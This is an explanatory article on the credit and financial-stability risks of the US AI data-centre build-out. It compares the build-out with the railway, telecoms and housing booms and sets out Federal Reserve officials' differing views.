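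The estimate could be too high or too low. Data processing includes ordinary web hosting and search engines, so some of its growth had little to do with AI. But the data end in 2024, before most of the borrowing. The method measures shocks to productivity and deliberately excludes the effects of building up equipment, so it would not capture a sudden halt in data-centre construction. Muñoz Henao and Sly also found that the securities and investment industry had added to volatility, and thought AI-related investment might be partly responsible, but they did not measure that link. Their result is therefore weak evidence about credit risk in either direction.

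#### The effect on jobs

AI could also affect volatility through the jobs in which people use it. Muñoz Henao and Sly matched employment records for 739 occupations with Anthropic's index of AI use. Employment had been between 15.5% and 22.5% more volatile, depending on the method, in the 338 occupations with some measured AI use than in the 401 with none. Workers in the occupations with AI use also found new jobs faster, and after losing a job they were about a third less likely to leave the labour force.

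If AI made the whole workforce more responsive, *ψ* would rise and amplify every industry's shocks. For example, a rise in *ψ* from 1 to 1.1 would increase the economy's volatility by 5%, more than the growth of the AI-producing industries did.

It is far from clear that this will happen. The employment records run from 1997 to 2024, mostly before workers had access to modern AI. They show that people now use AI in jobs that were already volatile, but they don't show that AI caused the volatility. If AI eventually replaces many of these workers and they move to steadier occupations, employment could become less volatile. In an August 2026 presentation, *U.S. Economic Developments and Outlook*, Sly (2026) said cautiously that AI technologies "appear to be oriented toward" the more volatile parts of the economy.

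### A narrow expansion of US industry

The build-out could also leave the United States with factories that depend on AI spending, though so far this has happened only on a small scale. In the Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?*, published on 13 October 2026, Nida Çakır Melek finds that almost all the new capacity is in industries that make computers, communications equipment and semiconductors. These industries account for about 3% of US manufacturing output. Capacity in the rest of manufacturing is still below its pre-pandemic level.

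Capacity is the most that factories could produce with the equipment they have. If an industry with 3% of manufacturing capacity grows by a third, it adds only 1% to the total. A decline of about 1% in all other manufacturing capacity would offset that gain.

The finding shows that US suppliers have not expanded broadly to serve AI companies. It doesn't mean that those companies have built little with their money, because data centres don't count as manufacturing. Çakır Melek finds that where AI demand puts the most pressure on suppliers, the economy has adjusted through higher prices and more imports.

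For lenders, this means that if AI spending collapsed, fewer American factories would sit idle with unpaid loans, and foreign suppliers would bear more of the damage. But high prices can also make a data centre look like better collateral than it is. Suppose a site costs $10 billion during a shortage, and lenders provide $8 billion of it. Two years later the shortage has ended, and a company could build an identical site for $7.5 billion. A buyer who can wait would be unlikely to pay more than that for the old one, so it would no longer fully cover the loan, even if every machine still worked.

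Rising prices also make it harder for the Fed to fight inflation while protecting borrowers. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, warns that inflation could bring down asset prices before AI's benefits arrive. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more?* reaches a milder conclusion, that AI is "moderately heating up" the economy in the meantime.

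The economy's dependence on a few buyers has probably changed more than its factories have. The Minneapolis Fed reports that capital spending by the five hyperscalers was $200 billion in 2024 and may approach $1 trillion by 2027. Measured against total US private investment of about $5.5 trillion, their spending would rise from under 4% to about 18%. The true share is smaller because the companies also build abroad, but few industries could replace that much demand quickly. The five companies' boards could cut the spending within a year, so the dependence will last only as long as they think AI is worth it.

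Loans are easier to repay if customers throughout the economy profit from AI. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, February 2026) reported that US productivity had risen above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, with a few industries accounting for most of the gain. Productivity grew faster in industries that had adopted more AI, but adoption explained little of the change in which industries drove growth. Those findings were early, and AI has improved a great deal since. But if the gains stayed concentrated in a few industries, AI companies would have to earn most of their money from a small group of customers.

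### Is AI becoming too big to fail?

In a speech on 4 August 2026, Schmid questioned how the AI industry was financing itself. According to Reuters' *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now*, he described a circle of commitments that runs from a data centre to an energy provider to the local community, and asked whether it was "getting too leveraged".

Several lenders can each have a sensible reason to lend and still all rely on the same data-centre tenant. Suppose an electricity company borrows $1 billion to build a power plant for a data centre, and the town borrows $50 million for roads, expecting to repay it from the site's property taxes. If the tenant leaves and the data centre closes, the electricity company loses its largest customer, the town loses the taxes, and households may have to pay higher bills. This is not quite the same as circular financing, in which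 a chip maker invests in its own customers.

Some of Schmid's colleagues were less concerned. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, told Reuters that this was not "a bubble kind of situation" and that the borrowing companies had high earnings. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed said that the amount and growth of the investment could look "very worrisome" on their own, but that many commitments were still only announcements.

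Williams's reassurance depends on future earnings as well as present ones. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that the five largest US technology firms "risk bankruptcy" unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. That spending was $380 billion in 2025 and could double in 2026. Bankruptcy still looks unlikely for the hyperscalers other than Oracle, since their debts are about a year's earnings or less. The argument applies better to a future in which they have kept spending at this rate for years and the profits haven't come.

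#### How an expected rescue changes lending

The belief that a government will rescue an industry can do harm even if no rescue ever happens. A lender normally breaks even at a spread of about *p* × *L*, the yearly chance of default times the fraction of the loan lost. If it also believes there is a chance *g* that the government will cover the loss, it needs only

spread ≈ *p* × *L* × (1 − *g*).

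If the lender in the hypothetical $80 million data-centre loan expects no rescue, it must charge 2.5%, or $2 million a year, to break even. If it thinks a rescue is 60% likely, it can break even by charging 1%, or $0.8 million. The data centre is no safer, but its owner saves $1.2 million a year and may decide to build another one.

The lender also has less reason to check the tenant's finances or insist on good collateral, since somebody else will probably pay for a mistake. Economists call this moral hazard. The problem can grow, because cheap loans make the industry larger, and a larger industry is harder for a government to let fail. Lenders would also favour the biggest borrowers, expecting the government to protect them first, so a small cloud company with sound finances could pay more for a loan than a large, reckless one.

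The prices of AI debt suggest that lenders aren't counting on a full government rescue. The Next Web's *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’* reports that the price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default reached a record after the company made AI deals worth $750 billion. Investors who were sure the government would protect them wouldn't pay more for that insurance. Investors may still expect some help, because the higher price shows only that perceived risk grew faster than any hope of a rescue.

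#### Whom would a government rescue?

The case for rescuing an AI company is weaker than the case for rescuing a bank. When a large bank fails, customers may lose access to their money overnight, and other banks may face runs. A bankrupt data-centre owner, however, can keep its servers running while a court finds a buyer. A government that relied on an AI developer's models could pay to keep the service going and still let the shareholders and lenders lose their money.

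Pressure for a rescue might come from the lenders instead. Judge, writing on interest.co.nz, expects that if short-term funding dried up, the Fed would be under "enormous pressure" to support non-bank lenders and data-centre debt. This kind of rescue is more plausible because a central bank could present it as help for the whole credit market. It would create much of the same moral hazard, since a fund that expects emergency loans can lend more freely now.

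The abstract of Sharma and George's paper doesn't mention a rescue, and Schmid neither predicted nor proposed one.

Gomes also warns that if the Fed tried too hard to prevent a boom and made productive AI investment too expensive, the expertise and infrastructure could develop in other countries, and the US might never regain its lead. Gomes doesn't want easy money either, and thinks central bankers should not choose which AI projects to fund. A rule that made banks hold more capital against credit lines to heavily indebted funds would fit that approach better than a general rise in interest rates, because it would make careless lending more expensive without raising the cost of a car-parts maker's loan for a new factory.

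## How serious is the danger compared with past investment booms?

The AI build-out could take a larger share of the US economy than the railway or telecoms booms did. But it involves much less debt than US housing did before 2008, and its biggest borrowers are financially far stronger. A bust in the next year or two would therefore probably look more like the telecoms crash than the 2008 crisis. This would become less likely if borrowing kept growing faster than the income from AI.

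| | US railways, 1870–1890 | US telecoms, 1996–2003 | US housing before 2008 | AI build-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending as a share of GDP | 2.24% | 1.10% | 6.6% at the 2005 peak | about 2% in 2025, and an average of 3.63% in one scenario for 2025–32 |
| Reliance on debt | heavy, mostly bonds | heavy, especially at new companies | very heavy, mostly mortgages | about a third of capex at the hyperscalers, more at neoclouds and SPVs |
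| Main borrowers | companies with unfinished lines | phone companies and start-ups | households, some with poor credit | very profitable companies and some weak ones |
| Who bore the losses | shareholders and bondholders, many of them European | shareholders, bondholders and suppliers | homeowners, banks and investors, with government rescues | shareholders would lose first, then lenders and guarantors |

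### Where the $10.3 trillion comes from

The 3.63% is an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, who presented *Financing the AI Buildout* at a Brookings Institution conference in September 2026. With a constant cost per gigawatt, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. A campus with 200 megawatts of power costs $8.2 billion, so a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) costs about $41 billion.
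2. Of roughly 527 gigawatts of possible new US capacity, companies complete 183 by 2032 and 117 later. They never complete the other 227.
3. The 183 gigawatts cost $7.5 trillion.
4. Companies also spend $2.8 trillion by 2032 on projects that open after that year.
5. The total is $10.3 trillion over eight years, or about $1.3 trillion a year, which is 3.63% of GDP.

In a March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP. The draft used the same cost per gigawatt and had slightly more capacity opening by 2032, so the increase since then comes from counting early spending on later projects. It makes sense to count this spending because builders need the money years before a site opens.

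The estimate depends most on how much of their planned capacity companies build. If they completed 120 gigawatts by 2032 instead of 183, the total would fall to about $7.7 trillion, or 2.7% of GDP. *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* (Schneider, 2026) describes the 183 gigawatts as a conservative estimate, but adding that much would more than quadruple the 57 gigawatts now installed. Electricity supply could keep companies from building it all. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that a 200-megawatt campus running continuously uses as much electricity as 170,000 average US homes. At that rate, 183 gigawatts would use as much as about 155 million homes, more than the number of US households.

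The national total also depends on the price of chips. The $8.2 billion campus holds about 1,170 racks of Nvidia chips at $4 million each, or $4.7 billion in all, more than half of its cost. If racks became a quarter cheaper, the national total would fall to about $8.8 trillion, unless companies spent the savings on more racks.

Economic growth makes less difference. The March draft assumed that nominal GDP would grow by 5% a year. If it grew by 4%, the same spending would be about 3.8% of GDP instead of 3.63%.

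### Is it larger than the railway boom?

Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that the AI build-out was "50% larger than the second-largest", the railways, according to Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*. The estimates in the table give a bigger gap, about 60%. But the railway figure may be too low. Van Nieuwerburgh cautioned that it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, and that the historical figures rest on different bases, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

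This omission could reverse the ranking. Chips, like locomotives, wear out sooner than the structures around them. Chips and other computing equipment make up about two-thirds of the AI figure. Without them, the remaining spending on buildings and power would average about 1.15% of GDP, roughly half the railway figure.

The choice of years also makes AI look larger than past booms. The averages for railways and telecoms include the slumps after 1873 and 2000, while the AI scenario has no slump. If AI spending ran at 3.63% of GDP for four years and at half that rate for the next four, its eight-year average would be about 2.7%.

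Even the historical figures changed between the two drafts. The estimate for telecoms rose from 0.8% to 1.10%, and the estimate for interstate highways fell from 1.6% to a little over 1%. The AI build-out is clearly one of the largest investment booms in US history, but the evidence is too rough to show that it is 50% larger than the railways.

For lenders, the total including chips is still the more useful figure, because somebody has to finance the chips as well.

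### Is it smaller than the housing boom?

Housing investment reached 6.6% of GDP in 2005. Slok found that data-centre investment was still less than half that size but was accelerating faster than housing had before the crash, according to The Next Web's *The Fed can’t agree on how worried to be*.

The size comparison could soon be out of date. Energy Central's *Nat Bullard’s annual “State of Decarbonization” report reveals a massive capex peak* puts spending on technology infrastructure at about 2% of US GDP in 2025. If that share rose by the same amount each year and averaged Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.63% from 2025 to 2032, it would pass half of housing's peak in 2028 and reach about 5.3% in 2032.

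Slok's employer, Apollo, earns money by arranging AI loans. This conflict of interest matters more for his choice of comparison than for his figures, which anyone can check against public statistics. AI investment looks small compared with housing, as almost any investment boom would, but it already looks large compared with telecoms. Slok's point about speed, however, does little to promote AI lending.

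Housing also takes up several percent of GDP in an ordinary year, because people always need homes. The housing boom added perhaps two percentage points. Spending on AI data centres was tiny a few years ago, so nearly all of it is new, and a larger share of it could disappear than of housing investment.

Construction spending is a poor guide to the danger because families in the housing boom also borrowed against houses that already existed. US home mortgages roughly doubled between 2001 and 2007, to more than $10 trillion, or over 70% of GDP. The $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing is about 3.4% of GDP. Even if companies borrowed half of Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion and repaid none of it by 2032, AI debt would be about 12% of GDP that year.

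This is a strong reason to expect smaller losses than in 2008, but it doesn't rule out a crisis. Subprime mortgages, the loans to households with poor credit that set off the 2008 crisis, came to only about $1.3 trillion in 2007, or 9% of GDP. They did so much damage because banks and funds had bought them with borrowed money, much of it due within days or weeks. So the danger from AI debt depends on who holds it and how those holders fund themselves, as well as on how much of it there is.

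### How much of it is borrowed?

Railway and telecoms companies also relied heavily on bonds. Cash from existing businesses pays for much more of the AI build-out, but its share is shrinking. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a 2025 forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley that the hyperscalers' extra computing needs would cost $2.9 trillion in 2025–28, with debt covering about 40%:

| Type of debt | Forecast for 2025–28 | Share of the debt |
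|---|---|---|
| Private credit | about $800 billion | 70% |
| Corporate bonds | about $200 billion | 17% |
| Structured finance | about $150 billion | 13% |

Morgan Stanley's bond forecast was far too low. By S&P's count, hyperscalers and related companies sold $225 billion of bonds in the first half of 2026, more than Morgan Stanley had expected over four years. Some of these bonds may have replaced private loans, but a forecast that was so wrong within a year is weak support for any claim about how much debt the build-out will need by 2032.

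Hyperscalers' bonds are safer for the financial system than SPV debt, because the hyperscaler owes the money itself and the public can see the debt. Lenders to an SPV take more risk, and at least in Meta's case they charged a higher interest rate for it. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the rate on the debt for the Hyperion campus is at least one percentage point higher than Meta would have paid on its own bonds. According to Brown, this adds more than $5 billion to the cost over the life of the deal.

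The extra interest is mildly reassuring because it shows that Hyperion's lenders knew they were taking more risk than Meta's bondholders. Before 2008, many investors bought top-rated mortgage securities for very little extra yield because they thought the risk was almost zero. But part of the extra interest on Hyperion's debt may compensate lenders for holding debt that is hard to sell, so it doesn't show that they priced the risk correctly.

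### How strong are the borrowers?

Many railway companies sold bonds before they had laid the track whose revenue was supposed to pay the interest. New telecoms companies also borrowed to build networks before they had enough customers. The hyperscalers, in contrast, had large profits from other businesses before the AI boom began.

Their finances are weakening, though. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five companies' combined capex will exceed $800 billion in 2026 and pass their operating cash flow for the first time. Lenzu (2026), in *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises*, reports that the largest US technology firms already spent more on investment than they earned from operations in the third quarter of 2025. The dates may differ because depreciation makes earnings lower than cash flow, so capex exceeds earnings sooner.

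The hyperscalers' credit also supports borrowing for weaker companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating at the time of the March draft, and Van Nieuwerburgh thought neither could have supported financing on this scale alone. Both rent computing from hyperscalers, and lenders finance the sites because a hyperscaler has signed the lease. A lender to such a site is safe as long as the hyperscaler can pay the rent without revenue from its AI customers. Neoclouds have no comparable resources to fall back on, and they are the closest equivalent to the telecoms start-ups.

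All of these borrowers will need much more income from AI. According to Schneider, Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the industry needs about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return. Brown puts that return at 10% and the revenue at roughly 9% of GDP. A 10% return on $10.3 trillion is only about $1 trillion, so most of the revenue would presumably go to running costs and replacing chips.

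Van Nieuwerburgh starts from OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of roughly $100 billion a year, which would have to grow by about 80% a year. It is growing faster than that now, but few companies have kept up such a pace for six years, and none from a starting point this high. If other companies' AI sales count too, the required growth is lower, at about 63% a year from a starting point of $200 billion. US data centres also serve customers abroad, so American customers wouldn't have to pay the whole 9% of GDP.

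Lenders could be repaid in full even if the industry fell well short of this target. If debt paid for 40% of the $10.3 trillion at an interest rate of 7%, the yearly interest would be about $290 billion. Revenue of $2.5 trillion would greatly disappoint shareholders, but it might still cover running costs and debt payments. The main danger for lenders is that the shortfall would be uneven, with some borrowers earning plenty and others almost nothing.

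### Who lost money in the earlier busts?

Railway losses spread to both banks and bondholders. In 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed because it couldn't sell enough Northern Pacific Railway bonds, and a wider panic followed. After another panic in 1893, companies with about a quarter of US railway track went into receivership, in which a court-appointed manager runs a business that can't pay its debts. Many bondholders had to accept less than they were owed, though most trains kept running.

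The journalist Derek Thompson notes that government loans and land grants supported the transcontinental railways, while rich private companies pay for most of the AI build-out. The US government therefore has less of its own money at stake than it did with the railways. Thompson also says the economy depends heavily on AI today, as it did on the transcontinental lines in the late 19th century. A slump in AI investment could therefore hurt people who had lent nothing to it.

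Telecoms losses were large but did less damage to the financial system. WorldCom, a US phone company, went bankrupt in 2002 with about $41 billion of debt. Shareholders lost trillions of dollars in the wider technology crash, but the 2001 recession lasted only eight months and no major US bank failed. Much of the loss fell on people who had bought shares with their own money.

In the subprime crisis, housing losses hit institutions that had borrowed too much to absorb them. The US government had to take over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and put money into the largest banks. Professor Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that "this opacity of all these special purpose vehicles" is "somewhat reminiscent" of that crisis.

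AI debt resembles subprime debt in some ways, but the resemblance is limited because there is less AI debt and many of its holders are insurers and pension funds that invest for the long term. The resemblance is stronger where a credit fund has borrowed heavily from a bank or promised its investors quick withdrawals.

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a railway-style AI bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Such takeovers would hurt competition but could help lenders. If Microsoft bought a struggling neocloud and took over its debts, the neocloud's lenders would have a far safer borrower. If the neocloud went bankrupt and Microsoft bought only its chips at half price, the lenders could still lose a lot.

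Van Nieuwerburgh expects a bust of some kind, saying that "sooner or later, we're going to have oversupply", as in every property cycle. The prediction is of falling prices and rents, not a banking crisis. The paper says that the risks "do not imply that financial distress is imminent", and that strong growth in AI use could produce stable income.

### Why do Federal Reserve officials disagree?

In August 2026, Williams of the New York Fed was not especially worried about leverage because the main borrowers earn so much, while Daly and Schmid were more worried. The Next Web puts large technology companies' AI spending pledges at nearly $2.4 trillion, though Daly cautioned that many commitments were still only announcements.

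Two Fed officials took a position between these views in speeches in November 2025. According to Treasury Today's *Fed governors explore AI financial-stability risk* (2025), Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, saw important differences from the dot-com bubble, and Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, saw differences from the conditions that led to the Great Recession. Both thought the financial system was sound.

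Jefferson said that if AI investment came to need a lot more debt, leverage in the sector could increase, "and so could the losses if sentiment toward AI shifts". Companies have since borrowed much more, but leverage, which also depends on income, has risen less than debt because the hyperscalers' earnings have grown too. The increase in leverage that Jefferson described has clearly happened at Oracle, but hardly at the other four hyperscalers.

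Cook was more worried about complexity. Cook thought private credit's links with heavily indebted financial firms gave losses more ways to spread, though private credit was not a danger in itself. Cook also noted that such lending arrangements had not "been through a full credit cycle", meaning nobody had seen how they performed in a serious downturn.

Evidence from November 2026 suggests that concern about AI has grown and widened. In the survey for the Fed's Financial Stability Report of 13 November, respondents mentioned AI more often than any other risk. Ten days later, Williams said in a speech that AI investment was one of three forces behind inflation, along with tariffs and geopolitical conflicts. According to Duprey (2026), in *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat*, inflation was about 3.5%, above the Fed's 2% target, and Williams thought that faster AI investment could raise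 prices further, especially for semiconductors.

Williams also described a "two-track" economy, in which AI investment and wealthy households support growth while home building and other construction weaken. This makes his August remark about leverage less reassuring, though it doesn't contradict it. The Fed's benchmark interest rate was between 3.75% and 4%, and markets expected another quarter-point rise on 9 December. That rise would cost a neocloud with $10 billion of floating-rate debt an extra $25 million a year. The sum would be negligible for a hyperscaler, but Williams's argument about profitable borrowers doesn't apply to the neocloud.

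#### Facts and judgements

More data could settle several of these disagreements, including how much of the announced spending will happen. Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario, in which 43% of the possible capacity is never completed, supports Daly's doubts about announcements. Construction records over the next few years will show whether that share is too high or too low.

It is also unclear how much of the risk lies outside the hyperscalers. Williams looked at the main borrowers and Cook at the lenders behind private credit, so both could be right. Better records of who has lent to credit funds would show which part of the system matters more. Officials also disagree about AI companies' future income, which can't be settled until the companies report it.

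Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, says economists can estimate roughly how much falling share prices and lower AI spending would reduce demand. But he says damage from fragile financing is "a lot harder to assess".

Officials could agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do. Suppose they all think there is a 2% chance each year of an AI credit crisis that would cost 10% of GDP, or $3.2 trillion. The average cost is then $64 billion a year, and a rule that halved the chance would save an average of $32 billion a year. An official who cares only about averages would support the rule if it cost less than $32 billion a year. Another might accept a cost of $60 billion a year, because a crisis puts millions of people out of work at once and its victims can't easily insure themselves.

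An official who thought the yearly chance was only 0.5% would value the same rule at $8 billion. Better data on AI loans could narrow the gap between $8 billion and $32 billion, which comes from a disagreement about probability. It could not narrow the gap between $32 billion and $60 billion, which comes from how much weight each official gives to avoiding a disaster.
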